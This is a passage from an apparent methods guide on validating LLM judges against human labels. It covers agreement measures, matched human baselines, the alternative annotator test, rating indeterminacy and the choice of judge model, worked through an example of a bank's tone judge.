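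Piccioli and colleagues consider AC2 the more faithful figure. AC2 does reflect that both experts rated nearly all the summaries excellent, but kappa reflects that they never both rated the same summary lower. With only six lower scores, this lack of overlap may easily be chance, so we can't tell from the data whether the two experts share a standard for weaker summaries.

The last column of the table gives the strongest reason for the bank not to rely on AC1. When 5% of replies are FAILs, a judge that passes everything scores 0.95, higher than the 0.87 of the judge that catches most of the bad replies. AC1 can describe how often two people agree when nearly everything is good, but evaluating a judge meant to find rare failures requires a measure that drops when the judge misses them.

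AC1 values also can't be interpreted on the same scale as kappa values. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against describing AC1 with the verbal labels used for kappa. A team that switches to AC1 because its kappa looked low will nearly always report a higher number without having improved agreement.

Collot and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting recall separately for good and bad replies, which mathematically doesn't depend on the mix of the two. Recall can still change in practice, because a deliberate search for bad replies doesn't find every kind of failure. If the bank's 30 bad replies came mostly from customer complaints, the judge may catch fewer than 70% of the milder failures that nobody complained about.

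### Scores on a scale

For scores on a scale, the usual choice is weighted kappa, which gives each mismatch a penalty according to its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights the penalty is the gap between the two scores, and with quadratic weights, which the empathy study used, it is the gap squared. If every mismatch has the same penalty, the formula gives ordinary kappa.

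Krippendorff's alpha also divides observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracts the result from 1. It estimates the expected disagreement from all the raters' scores pooled together. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, recommends alpha because it works with any number of raters, with labels or scores, and when some raters have skipped items. On the bank's PASS/FAIL table, alpha is 0.61, the same as kappa to two decimal places.

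Correlation is different because it doesn't require the scores to match. Pearson's version looks for a straight-line relationship, while Spearman's and Kendall's use only the order of the items. Suppose the staff and a judge score five replies for tone:

| Reply | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 1 |

The judge scores every reply exactly one point too low, yet its scores have a perfect correlation of 1.00 with the staff's. If a reply needs a 4 to pass, the staff would pass three of the five and the judge would pass one.

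How bad this looks varies widely across the other measures. Ordinary kappa is −0.25, linear weighted kappa is 0.29, quadratic weighted kappa is 0.68 and alpha with squared gaps is 0.65. Quadratic weights give a high score here because squaring makes a one-point miss count for little compared with the gaps of three or four points that chance would sometimes produce. So a report that gives "weighted kappa" without naming the weights is hard to interpret, and it should also include the share of exact matches.

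A judge whose scores have high correlation but low agreement with people's may still be repairable. If it scores every reply a point too low, for example, a team could add a point to every score. A judge whose scores correlate poorly with people's puts the replies in the wrong order, and no simple adjustment will fix that.

### Testing correlation first and kappa second

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) turned this distinction into a two-step test and applied it to 54 models. The models compared 1,994 answers to factual questions with reference answers and scored them as wrong, partly right or right. Three trained annotators had scored every answer.

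In the first step, a model's scores had to correlate with the annotators' average at 0.80 or more, and 36 models passed. In the second step, Han and colleagues calculated each model's average kappa with the three annotators and compared it with the annotators' average kappa with one another, which was about 0.80. A model passed if its average was no more than one standard deviation below the annotators' average, using the standard deviation of the annotators' three pairwise kappas.

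Of the 36 models, 27 passed. Han and colleagues call 23 of them "human-like". They call the other four "super-consistent" because these were more than one standard deviation above the human average. They leave open whether those four were better than a typical annotator or had missed subtleties that made people disagree.

To justify the second step, the paper describes a hypothetical judge that always scores 0.3 points too low, with a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. None of the 54 models behaved like this. The nine that passed on correlation and failed on kappa had kappas of 0.71 to 0.75, not far below the human figure, and models with high correlations mostly had high kappas too. The second step seems to have worked mainly as a stricter pass mark, at least on this task. A judge may have little opportunity to score consistently too low when it has only three possible scores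 and a reference answer to check against, but it has much more when scoring tone on a ten-point scale.

The pass mark also depends on a standard deviation calculated from only three numbers, and the study recalculated that deviation for each model. As a result, Mixtral 8x7B failed with a kappa of 0.754 while Qwen2.5 32B passed with 0.753. The ranking is of little use now because the models date from 2025 or earlier, but the order of the tests is sensible. Correlation quickly rules out judges whose scores don't separate good answers from bad ones, and an agreement measure then checks whether the remaining judges use the scale as people do.

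### Setting a target

The best-known thresholds for kappa come from Landis and Koch, two statisticians who published a set of verbal labels in 1977:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0.00 to 0.20 | slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | almost perfect |

Chrome for Developers sets a minimum of 0.61 for agreement between experts, which is the bottom of Landis and Koch's "substantial" band. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their cutoffs were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. Arize advises against universal thresholds, and James points out that not all researchers accept these cutoffs.

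Labels such as "substantial" can mean little for a kappa score. The bank's judge has a kappa of 0.61, just enough to be "substantial", but the interval runs from well inside "moderate" almost to the top of "substantial". On ordinary replies, with 5% FAILs, the same judge would have a kappa of 0.34, which is only "fair".

Google's 85% target for raw agreement is also a convention, and the bank's judge misses it by one reply. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports raw agreement from 13 studies that compared judges with medical experts. It ranged from 66% to 96% with a median of 83%, so at least seven of the judges would have missed Google's target. In one study, the judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority on only 51%.

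A team can start from the consequences of each kind of mistake instead of borrowing a threshold. Collot and colleagues compare two judges that look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contain real violations.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations missed | 20 | 36 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

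B scores higher on raw agreement and F1, while A scores higher on balanced accuracy. B misses 16 more violations than A but raises 64 fewer false alarms. Collot and colleagues conclude that A is the better judge, but that holds only if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. This is very likely true for safety violations, but may not be for style violations such as a chatbot using too many adjectives.

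Balanced accuracy gives more weight to mistakes on the rarer class. This set has 11 times as many harmless responses as violations, so one missed violation lowers the score as much as 11 false alarms. Raw agreement counts the two mistakes equally. A team that picks one of these measures is therefore also choosing how much weight to give each kind of mistake, even if it hasn't thought about it.

Collot and colleagues' preference is well founded for comparing two versions of a product, because the difference between the judge's FAIL rates for the two versions is the real difference multiplied by Youden's J (recall on FAIL + recall on PASS − 1). The bank's judge has a J of 0.60, so if a new version of the assistant cut bad replies from 10% to 5%, the judge's FAIL rate would fall by three percentage points, from 16% to 13%. Balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as J.

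In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy identified the best judge for ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 68% for raw agreement and 62% for F1. The simulated judges' error rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so many did worse than chance. The gaps between the three measures may therefore be different for real judges.

In other uses, one type of error is much worse than another. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) examines models that decide which papers belong in a literature review. If a model lets in an irrelevant paper, a researcher will usually notice when reading the full text, but a relevant paper that it rejects is probably lost. The study reports the number of relevant papers lost separately, because two models with similar F1 scores can lose very different numbers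 of them.

The bank wants its judge to flag bad replies so that staff can read them. Suppose reading a reply costs £1 of staff time and each bad reply that staff don't read costs £10 in complaints and lost goodwill. Per 1,000 ordinary replies, the current judge flags 130 and misses 15 bad ones, for a total of £280. Going without a judge would cost £500, and reading every reply would cost £1,000.

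Suppose a stricter version of the prompt catches 90% of bad replies but passes only 80% of good ones. It flags 235 replies and misses 5 bad ones, for a total of £285. The two versions cost about the same, and the stricter one is the better choice if a missed reply costs more than £10.50. Judged by raw agreement alone, the current version would look clearly better, at 89% against 80.5%.

Few teams can say exactly what a gushing reply costs them in money, but most can say how many errors they would tolerate from a judge. If the bank will accept at most 10 missed bad replies and 100 false alarms per 1,000 replies, its judge must catch at least 40 of the 50 bad replies and pass at least 850 of the 950 good ones. That sets the targets at 0.80 for recall on FAIL and about 0.89 for recall on PASS.

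The judge's recall was 0.70 on FAIL and 0.90 on PASS, so it seems to miss the first target and just meet the second. Both verdicts are uncertain, because the intervals extend up to 0.83 for FAIL and down to 0.81 for PASS. To be fairly sure of meeting the first target, the bank would want the whole interval above 0.80. The judge would then have to catch 29 of 30 bad replies, or 88 of 100. A team that can't collect more bad replies should either accept the uncertainty or set a target that its held-out set can test.

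Even a judge that meets its target shouldn't simply replace people in a comparison. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good groups, and ordinary statistical tests on the judge's scores often showed differences that didn't exist. On five-point scales, the risk of such false differences was greatest when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90 on several common measures, and it returned to the normal level only above 0.99. For PASS/FAIL grades, a higher kappa reduced the risk but didn't remove it.

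The judge's remaining errors can all be in the same direction. Suppose the bank's judge scores long replies slightly too high, and the new version of the assistant writes longer ones. The judge will then favour the new version even if customers would notice no difference in tone, and grading 10,000 replies will only make the false result look more certain.

### Separate figures for each criterion

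*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on chatbots' replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The judges checked each reply against seven criteria, such as whether it validated a delusion or stigmatised the user. Overall kappas with the human consensus were 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. Kappas on single criteria ranged from 0.34 (Kimi) to 1.00 (Gemini).

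If the bank also had a judge for factual accuracy that matched people on 95% of replies, and its tone judge matched on 73%, it could truthfully report 84% agreement overall. Readers couldn't tell from that average that the tone judge was barely better than one that passed every reply.

Combining several criteria into one vague score can also make a usable judge look unreliable. Andersson reports a kappa of 0.47 for a judge using a five-point quality score. After splitting the score into three yes/no criteria and relabelling the same examples, Andersson measured a kappa of 0.78 on whether an answer was factually supported. The post gives no figures for the other two criteria, relevance and completeness, so agreement may not have improved on them.

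Even a single criterion can cover two faults. The bank's labellers noted whether each bad reply was too cold or too gushing. Suppose 18 of the 30 were gushing and 12 were cold, and the judge caught 17 of the gushing replies and 4 of the cold ones. Recall is then 0.94 for gushing, with an interval of 0.74 to 0.99, and 0.33 for coldness, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.61. The intervals don't overlap, so even this small sample is good evidence that the judge is much worse at recognising coldness. The overall recall of 0.70 is far from the recall for either fault. The bank would do better to collect more cold replies than to keep adjusting the rules about exclamation marks.

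## Comparing the judge with people who disagree

Every figure so far for the bank's judge is based on counting the staff's label as correct. But three people labelled each reply, and when they split two to one, the label is the majority's opinion. The judge is then marked wrong if it agrees with the third person. So 84% agreement could be poor or excellent, depending on how often a member of staff would match the same labels.

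Teams often compare the judge's agreement with the majority label to the agreement between two people, but this comparison favours the judge.

### Why the usual comparison flatters the judge

Suppose each reply has a correct grade, and each staff member independently gets it wrong 20% of the time. Two of them would then agree on 68% of replies, and the majority of three would be right on 89.6%, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of labelling mistakes.

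Now take a judge that is exactly as good as one member of staff, and also errs independently on 20% of replies. It matches the majority label when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 74%

The bank would report that its judge agrees with people 74% of the time while people agree with each other only 68% of the time, although the judge is no better than they are. The judge scores higher because it was compared with pooled labels, which are less noisy, while each person was compared with a single colleague's label, including that colleague's mistakes.

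The remedy is a matched human baseline, which scores a person against pooled labels, just as the judge is scored. The bank could ask a fourth member of staff to label the same replies and count how often that person matches the majority of the other three. In this example, the fourth person matches the majority 74% of the time, the same as the judge. To avoid relying on one person, the bank should compare each of the four with the majority of the other three, average the results, and score the judge against the same majorities.

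This doesn't work well with three labellers and two grades, because holding one out leaves two people, who have no majority when they disagree. The bank can instead average the judge's agreement with each labeller and compare that with the average agreement between pairs of labellers. Both averages are 68% here.

### What a matched baseline did to published results

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied a matched baseline to three earlier studies of LLM judges in software engineering. The judges graded text about code, or the code itself, partly on qualities close to style:

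- 1,163 short summaries of code in Java or Python, each scored by three people from 1 to 5 for adequacy of content, conciseness and fluency
- 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to a change in code, each scored by six people from 0 to 4 for how well it explained what had changed and why
- 124 snippets of Java, each scored by nine students from 1 to 5 for readability.

For each benchmark, He and colleagues used the scores of the judge that the original study had reported as best (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4 or Mistral Large). The pooled label was the median of the human scores. For the baseline, they held out each person in turn and compared that person's scores with the median of the rest. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha.

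| Criterion | Person with person | Person with the others' median | Judge with everyone's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of summaries, Java | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Content of summaries, Python | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Conciseness, Java | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Conciseness, Python | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Fluency, Java | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Fluency, Python | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
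| Commit messages, why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

With the matched baseline, people score higher than the judge in all nine results, though the gap on the reasons for a change is only 0.03 and the gap on readability could be due to chance. On those two measures, the judge scores higher than the "person with person" column, so someone using the ordinary comparison would have concluded that these two judges did better than people.

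The baseline rose most on readability, from 0.23 to 0.40. We should expect this, because the students disagreed a great deal and the median of eight people removes much more noise than the median of two.

He and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on all three benchmarks, along with CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, two methods that combine several agents' judgments. None of the five beat the original judge on more than four of the nine comparisons. Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-4 on what a commit changed (0.54 against 0.41), but all three new models did worse than GPT-4 on why the change was made (0.60 to 0.64, against 0.75). SE-Jury reached 0.46 on readability, slightly above the human baseline, and −0.04 on why the change was made.

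These results show that a team can't swap in a stronger model and assume that agreement will rise. I wouldn't conclude that newer models are no better at judging, because He and colleagues reused the prompts that had worked best with the older judges, word for word. Nobody tuned the new models on these labels.

### Disputed items and the people who define them

An average over all commit messages can hide where a judge fails, so He and colleagues also grouped the messages by how much people agreed on them. For each of the 85 messages in the high-consensus group, people gave identical scores for how well it explained why the change was made. The low-consensus group held half of the 400 messages, and people's scores on this criterion differed by at least two points for each one.

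The judges often seemed to beat people on the low-consensus items, but this can happen for a reason unrelated to the judge.

If we keep only the replies on which the bank's three labellers split two to one, exactly one of the three pairs of people agrees on each reply, so agreement between people is 33%, however good they are. A judge that flipped a coin would match the majority on 50%. The matched baseline falls to 0%, because whenever we hold out one person and the other two agree, the person held out must be the one who disagreed. Choosing replies by people's disagreement makes the people look bad, even when the judge's grades play no part in the choice.

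He and colleagues used two controls to find out how much of the judges' lead came from this selection. In the first, which needs at least six labellers, three people decide which items count as disputed and three others supply the labels and the baseline. On the 200 disputed commit messages, GPT-4's agreement about the reasons for a change was 0.63, against 0.40 between people. The matched baseline was 0.57, which reduced the lead from 0.24 to 0.06. When separate people chose the items, the lead was 0.03. GPT-4 still led by 0.07 when compared with each person individually.

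The second control puts a human rater in the judge's place. On disputed summaries, GPT-4-turbo beat the matched baseline for content by 0.43 in both Java and Python, a large and statistically significant lead. He and colleagues then held out one of the three human raters to act as the judge, and counted a summary as disputed when the other two disagreed. The held-out rater led by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python. On the same summaries, against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30. GPT-4-turbo's lead therefore doesn't prove that it is superhuman, because an ordinary rater in the same position had a larger one.

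Selecting items this way also makes judges look too weak on the undisputed ones. When everyone has given the same score, a held-out person matches the others perfectly by definition, and any judge falls short of 1.00. He and colleagues checked this by regrouping the items without the held-out person's scores. Human agreement on the undisputed commit messages fell to 0.93 for what had changed and 0.76 for why. GPT-4 was still significantly below both. On readability, though, Mistral Large's shortfall on undisputed snippets fell from 0.27 to 0.13 and was no longer significant.

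For teams that need one number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement, which gives disputed items less weight. It uses three average gaps for each item: between people's scores, between the judge's score and people's, and between people's scores and those of a random scorer that uses each score as often as people do. The item's weight is the random gap minus the people's gap, or zero if that is negative. Then:

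Human-Ceiling Agreement = sum of weight × (random gap − judge's gap) / sum of weight × (random gap − people's gap)

A random scorer gets about 0, and people get 1. Suppose people use all five scores equally often. A reply that three people score 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, and one scored 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67. A reply scored 1, 3 and 5 is excluded because people's scores are further apart than random scores would be. A judge that gives a 4 to each of the first two replies gets 0.60.

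The measure is less useful when people agree poorly on nearly everything. On readability, the random scorer and the people were so close that the judges' scores ranged from 0.61 to 1.13 (CodeVisionary), mostly with overlapping margins. He et al. note that a score above 1 means a judge is closer to people's scores than people are to each other, which need not mean it judges more accurately.

### The alternative annotator test

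A matched baseline measures the gap between the judge and a person, but a team still has to decide whether the gap is small enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a test with a yes-or-no answer. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have labelled 100 of the bank's replies.

1. Set Ana's labels aside. For each reply, work out what share of the remaining people the judge agrees with, and what share Ana agrees with.
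2. Count the replies on which the judge's share is at least as high as Ana's, and those on which Ana's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from Ana's total, because a person costs more than a judge. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. Test whether the judge's total is significantly higher than Ana's reduced total. If it is, the judge has beaten Ana.
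5. Do the same for Ben and for Cleo, with a correction for running several tests.
6. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people, which here means two of the three.

When Ben and Cleo disagree about a reply, the judge and Ana each match exactly one of them, so they tie on that reply. The judge and Ana can score differently only on replies where Ben and Cleo agree.

Suppose they tie on 70 replies, the judge is closer on 14 and Ana is closer on 16. The judge is then at least as close as Ana on 84% of replies, and Ana is at least as close as the judge on 86%. The bank's staff are skilled annotators, so the allowance is 0.15. The test divides the difference, after the allowance, by its standard error:

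(0.86 − 0.84 − 0.15) / 0.055 = −2.4

If the judge were really worse than Ana by the full allowance, a result this low would occur by chance about 1% of the time. If the comparisons with Ben and Cleo give similar results, the judge beats all three even after the correction. With the same proportions on only 50 replies, it would narrowly fail to beat Ana.

The allowance decides the outcome here, because without it the judge would have no advantage over Ana. A pass therefore means that the judge is not much worse than a person, and the allowance sets how much worse it can be. Given enough replies, a judge could pass against an expert who was closer to the others on 19 more replies in every 100. The allowance is largest for experts, which is a little odd. Experts cost the most, but a team usually pays for them because mistakes matter.

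Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The statistical test needs at least 30 items, and they suggest a different test for smaller sets. In their experiments, when the best model for a dataset could pass with an allowance of 0.2, it usually needed fewer than 100 items and often fewer than 50. With an allowance of 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150.

They also assume that the items are a random sample and that the annotators' collective view is the right standard. With a random sample of the bank's replies, a judge could pass without catching any bad ones. For example, if Ana, Ben and Cleo agree on all of 100 ordinary replies, five of them bad, a judge that passes everything ties on 95 and loses on five. That 5-point loss is well within the 15-point allowance, so the judge beats all three people. The same judge would fail on the bank's held-out set,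 where 30% of replies are bad. Calderon and colleagues describe a modified version for unbalanced labels, which the bank would need for any random sample of its replies.

The test covered ten datasets and six models from 2024. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets, sometimes only with worked examples in the prompt. Results depended heavily on the criterion. When judging chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the ten qualities, often those that needed more emotional intelligence or a grasp of context.

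A failure doesn't always mean the judge is bad. If Ben and Cleo often disagree, their labels give little basis for comparing Ana with the judge, and the test will rarely find a significant difference. Calderon and colleagues see such failures as partly useful, because they can alert a team to unclear guidelines or unsuitable annotators. For tone, where disagreement is normal, a failure may reflect disagreement in the labels more than a fault in the judge.

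### When several grades are reasonable

Both methods take the labels as given. But if Ana grades a reply PASS and Ben grades it FAIL, they may hold opposite views of it, or they may both think either grade is reasonable and have picked different ones because the form allowed only one.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, show that forcing a choice in this way can lead a team to select the wrong judge when people and judges tend to settle borderline cases differently.

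Suppose that, of 100 replies, 60 are clearly good, 20 are clearly bad, and 20 could reasonably get either grade. The bank's staff give borderline replies a PASS. The bank is choosing between two judges:

| | Clearly good (60) | Clearly bad (20) | Borderline (20) | Matches staff labels | Gives a reasonable grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | passes all | fails all | fails all | 80% | 100% |
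| Judge B | passes all | fails 10, passes 10 | passes all | 90% | 90% |

Judge B scores higher than judge A on the usual measure, although B misses half of the clearly bad replies and A makes no clear mistakes. B scores higher because it tends to label borderline replies the same way the staff do.

Guerdan and colleagues would have each person mark every grade they consider reasonable for a reply. These grades form the person's response set. The bank would then calculate, for each reply, the share of people who would accept a PASS and the share who would accept a FAIL. It would also collect response sets from the judge and compute the average squared difference between the judge's shares and people's. The bank would also set a cutoff for action, such as counting a reply as bad if more than half of the staff would accept a FAIL.

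Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the standard approach could select a judge that was as much as 31% worse than the one their method selected at deciding which outputs to block and estimating how common a property was. In an example Guerdan posted with the study's software, the best judge ranked fourth when people had to choose one answer.

However, the human response sets in these experiments were simulated. An earlier draft, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), explains that the existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers varied how often a person who had picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. They based the range on how the models answered when asked for forced choices and for response sets. The 31% shows how much damage forced choices can do when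 people's habits differ from the judges', not how much they usually do.

The easiest remedy is to give labellers a rule for borderline replies, so that they don't decide by habit. The bank could add a third grade, "could go either way", or write in the rubric that a borderline reply should PASS and give the judge the same instruction. In the example above, that instruction might raise Judge A to 100% on the ordinary measure too. This only works if people agree on which replies are borderline, and for tone they often won't.

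A team that already has forced labels doesn't have to relabel everything. Guerdan and colleagues found that about 100 items with both a forced label and a response set were enough to estimate the missing response sets reasonably well. The bank could ask its staff to review its 100 validation replies and mark any where they would also have accepted the other grade.

### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

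It is mathematically possible for a judge to agree with humans more than humans agree with each other, even without pooled labels, although people often say it can't.

Suppose 60% of the bank's staff would pass a certain reply and 40% would fail it. Two staff members picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but a judge that passes the reply agrees with a random staff member 60% of the time. The judge's rate is higher because it always gives the most common grade, while people sometimes give the other one. This may partly explain why GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other in Zheng and colleagues' study.

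The real ceiling is higher. A judge can match individual people no more often than they give the most common grade, which is 60% of the time for this reply. The limit is higher still when the judge is compared with a panel's majority label. The majority of three random members of staff would choose PASS about 65% of the time, and the majority of a large enough panel would nearly always choose it. A judge that grades this reply PASS can therefore score 60%, 65% or nearly 100%, depending on how many labels the bank pools.

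Adjudicated labels, where people discuss their disagreements and settle on one grade, raise the limit in a similar way. The settled grade often differs from a labeller's first grade, so a judge can match it more often than the labellers' original grades did.

A judge that exceeds human agreement isn't necessarily better at judging. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal judge under their test always predicts the annotators' majority vote. If most of the bank's staff overlook a cold phrase, a judge that notices it would score lower than one that doesn't. A score above the human figure shows that the judge predicts the panel's typical answer more consistently than one member does. That is useful, and it may be all the bank wants for a house style that the panel has the authority to define.

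To claim more, the bank needs evidence from outside the panel. It could collect the replies on which the judge and the majority disagree and ask the customers who received them how they felt. If the replies that the judge failed but the staff passed annoyed customers, the judge would have detected a problem that the staff missed, and its lower agreement with the staff would count in its favor.

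## Choosing the judge model

The bank's judge caught 70% of the bad replies in the held-out set, but the bank needs it to catch at least 80%. The bank could keep revising the prompt or try another model. Most makers sell each generation in several tiers, such as full, mini and nano, and the largest model can cost more than ten times as much as the smallest.

A reasonable procedure is:

1. Pick three to five candidates from different tiers and at least two makers.
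2. Revise the prompt for each candidate on the tuning set, with about the same number of rounds for each.
3. Run every candidate on the same validation set, and save each grade and what it cost.
4. Compare the candidates reply by reply.
5. Take the cheapest candidate that meets the target on each criterion. Tone and factual accuracy may end up with different models.
6. Run the chosen judge once on the held-out set.

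The bank has already used its held-out set to test the old judge, so it needs freshly labelled replies for the last step. If the new judge misses the target on those replies, the bank will need another fresh set to test the runner-up.

### Starting large or small

Google suggests starting with a large model and scaling down, "or the other way round". For tone, starting large seems better because it makes it easier to find out why the judge disagrees with the labels. If the strongest model available can't match the labels after several rounds of revision, the rubric or the labels are probably at fault. If a small model can't match them, the model may be too weak, and a team that doesn't realise this may keep adding narrow rules to compensate. Running a large model on 100 replies also costs little compared with the staff time spent labelling them.

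Starting with a small model makes more sense when the bank already knows it can't use a large one, for example because the judge has to approve each reply before the customer sees it.

A quick check can rule out models that are too weak to be worth tuning. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) gave pairs of stories, one intact and one scrambled, to small models trained to judge creative writing. Most of them chose by position, and one preferred the scrambled story 60% of the time. The bank could start by giving each candidate model a few replies that are absurdly cold or gushing.

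Google also suggests using a fast, cheap judge for daily checks and a stronger one before a release. This works if the bank validates both judges and never compares one's pass rate with the other's. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models check answers to hard questions against reference answers. The models averaged 96.5% accuracy but made different kinds of mistakes. On the items where nearly all the judges agreed, some models' only errors were accepting wrong answers, while others' were rejecting correct ones. If the bank switched between two such judges, the pass rate could change even though the assistant hadn't.

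### Comparing two judges reply by reply

Suppose the bank tunes a large judge and a small one and runs both on its 100 validation replies. The large judge matches 86 labels and the small one matches 81.

| | Small judge right | Small judge wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large judge right | 77 | 9 | 86 |
| Large judge wrong | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

As in the earlier comparison of two prompts, only the replies that one judge alone gets right affect the result. There are 13 of them, and the large judge wins 9 to 4. A 95% interval for the difference between the judges, in percentage points, is:

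(9 − 4) ± 1.96 × √(9 + 4 − (9 − 4)²/100) = 5 ± 7, or about −2 to +12

If the bank had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of replies, the interval would have been about −5 to +15. Using the same replies for both judges makes the comparison more precise because hard replies tend to lower both scores.

An exact test treats the 13 replies as coin tosses. If the judges were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 would occur about 27% of the time (p = 0.27). At the usual 5% threshold, the bank hasn't found a difference.

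The small judge may still be worse than the large one. The interval includes a deficit of 12 points, and the test had little chance of detecting a smaller one. If the large judge were five points better, and only one of the two was correct on 13% of replies, a test on 100 replies would detect the difference only about one time in five. The bank would need about 400 replies to detect it four times in five.

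To show that the small judge is good enough, the bank should decide in advance how much worse it could acceptably be, then check that the interval excludes any larger shortfall. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) called two judges "separated" if the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, at "parity" if the 90% interval lay within five points of zero, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The bank's 90% interval runs from about −1 to +11, so its comparison is inconclusive. Inconclusive results are common even with more data. They used 5,003 judgments in nine sets to compare a cheap classifier with three LLM judges, and 11 of the 27 comparisons were inconclusive. However, they chose the five-point margin after collecting their results, which a team making a real decision should avoid.

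*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) clearly shows equivalence between judges that write one word at a time and judges that refine a whole draft at once. Their accuracy differed by 0.3 points, with an interval of about −4 to +4.5, within the margin of five points. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) calls its cheap judges competitive with the best ones, partly because nearly all their intervals on 200 proofs included the leader's score. This is weaker evidence, because wide intervals would produce the same overlap. The expensive judges' rankings of the proofs were also closer to people's, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.72, against 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap judges.

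The bank's targets concern two kinds of mistake, so it should also split the 13 replies by label. Suppose people failed 40 of the validation replies and passed 60:

| | Target | Large judge | Small judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on FAIL | 0.80 | 32 of 40 (0.80) | 27 of 40 (0.68) |
| Recall on PASS | about 0.89 | 54 of 60 (0.90) | 54 of 60 (0.90) |

The judges are equally good at passing good replies, and the whole five-point gap comes from bad replies that the small judge wrongly passes. The bank should therefore choose the large judge for the held-out test. The large judge only just meets the target on FAIL, with an interval of 0.65 to 0.90, so it could still fall short on new replies.

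### Three tiers of one model

*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) compared three tiers of GPT-5.4 as judges. Each of the benchmark's 1,753 items has a question and four answers, one of which is the best. The judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and got the item right only if it scored the best answer higher than the other three. Lail tried using a single score for each answer and using the average of up to eight scores.

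| Model | One score | Average of three | Average of eight | Average of eight, with a criterion | Cost per item, eight scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 78.4% | 81.5% | 83.6% | $0.066 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 74.8% | 79.2% | 81.5% | $0.015 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 65.4% | 71.4% | not tested | $0.006 |

A single score from the full model cost $0.013 per item. Eight scores from mini cost slightly more and were 7.5 points more accurate. Eight scores from nano cost less than half as much as the full model's single score and were about as accurate. Most of the gain came from the first three scores.

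The bank shouldn't expect averaging to help a PASS/FAIL judge this much. A judge that gives whole numbers from 1 to 10 often gives two answers the same score, and Lail counted every tie as a mistake. Averaging eight scores from the full model cut the number of ties from 353 to 77, which could account for the whole improvement. A PASS/FAIL judge grades one reply at a time, so it has no such ties. This fits Yamauchi and colleagues' finding that most of the benefit of averaging disappeared under a majority vote.

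The "criterion" in the table is one sentence added to a generic prompt, such as an instruction to focus on whether the mathematical reasoning is valid. Lail wrote one for each of the benchmark's five categories before running any experiments. With a single score, the criteria raised the full model's accuracy by three points and its cost by about 5%. They helped most in mathematics, where accuracy rose from 61% to 73%, though the intervals overlap slightly. With criteria and eight scores, mini was as accurate as the full model without criteria and cost about a quarter as much. A team with a vague prompt should improve the prompt before paying for a larger model. The bank's judge already has a detailed rubric, so adding criteria would help it less.

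Lail also tried using the full model only for answers where mini's eight scores varied widely, either replacing mini's scores or adding to them. This didn't work well because the spread of scores was only weakly related to mistakes, with a correlation of −0.13 between spread and correctness. Replacing the scores of some answers also rarely changed which of the four answers came first. One version, limited to an average of two calls to the full model per answer, got 74.9% of held-out items right. Averaging eight scores from mini was cheaper and more accurate.

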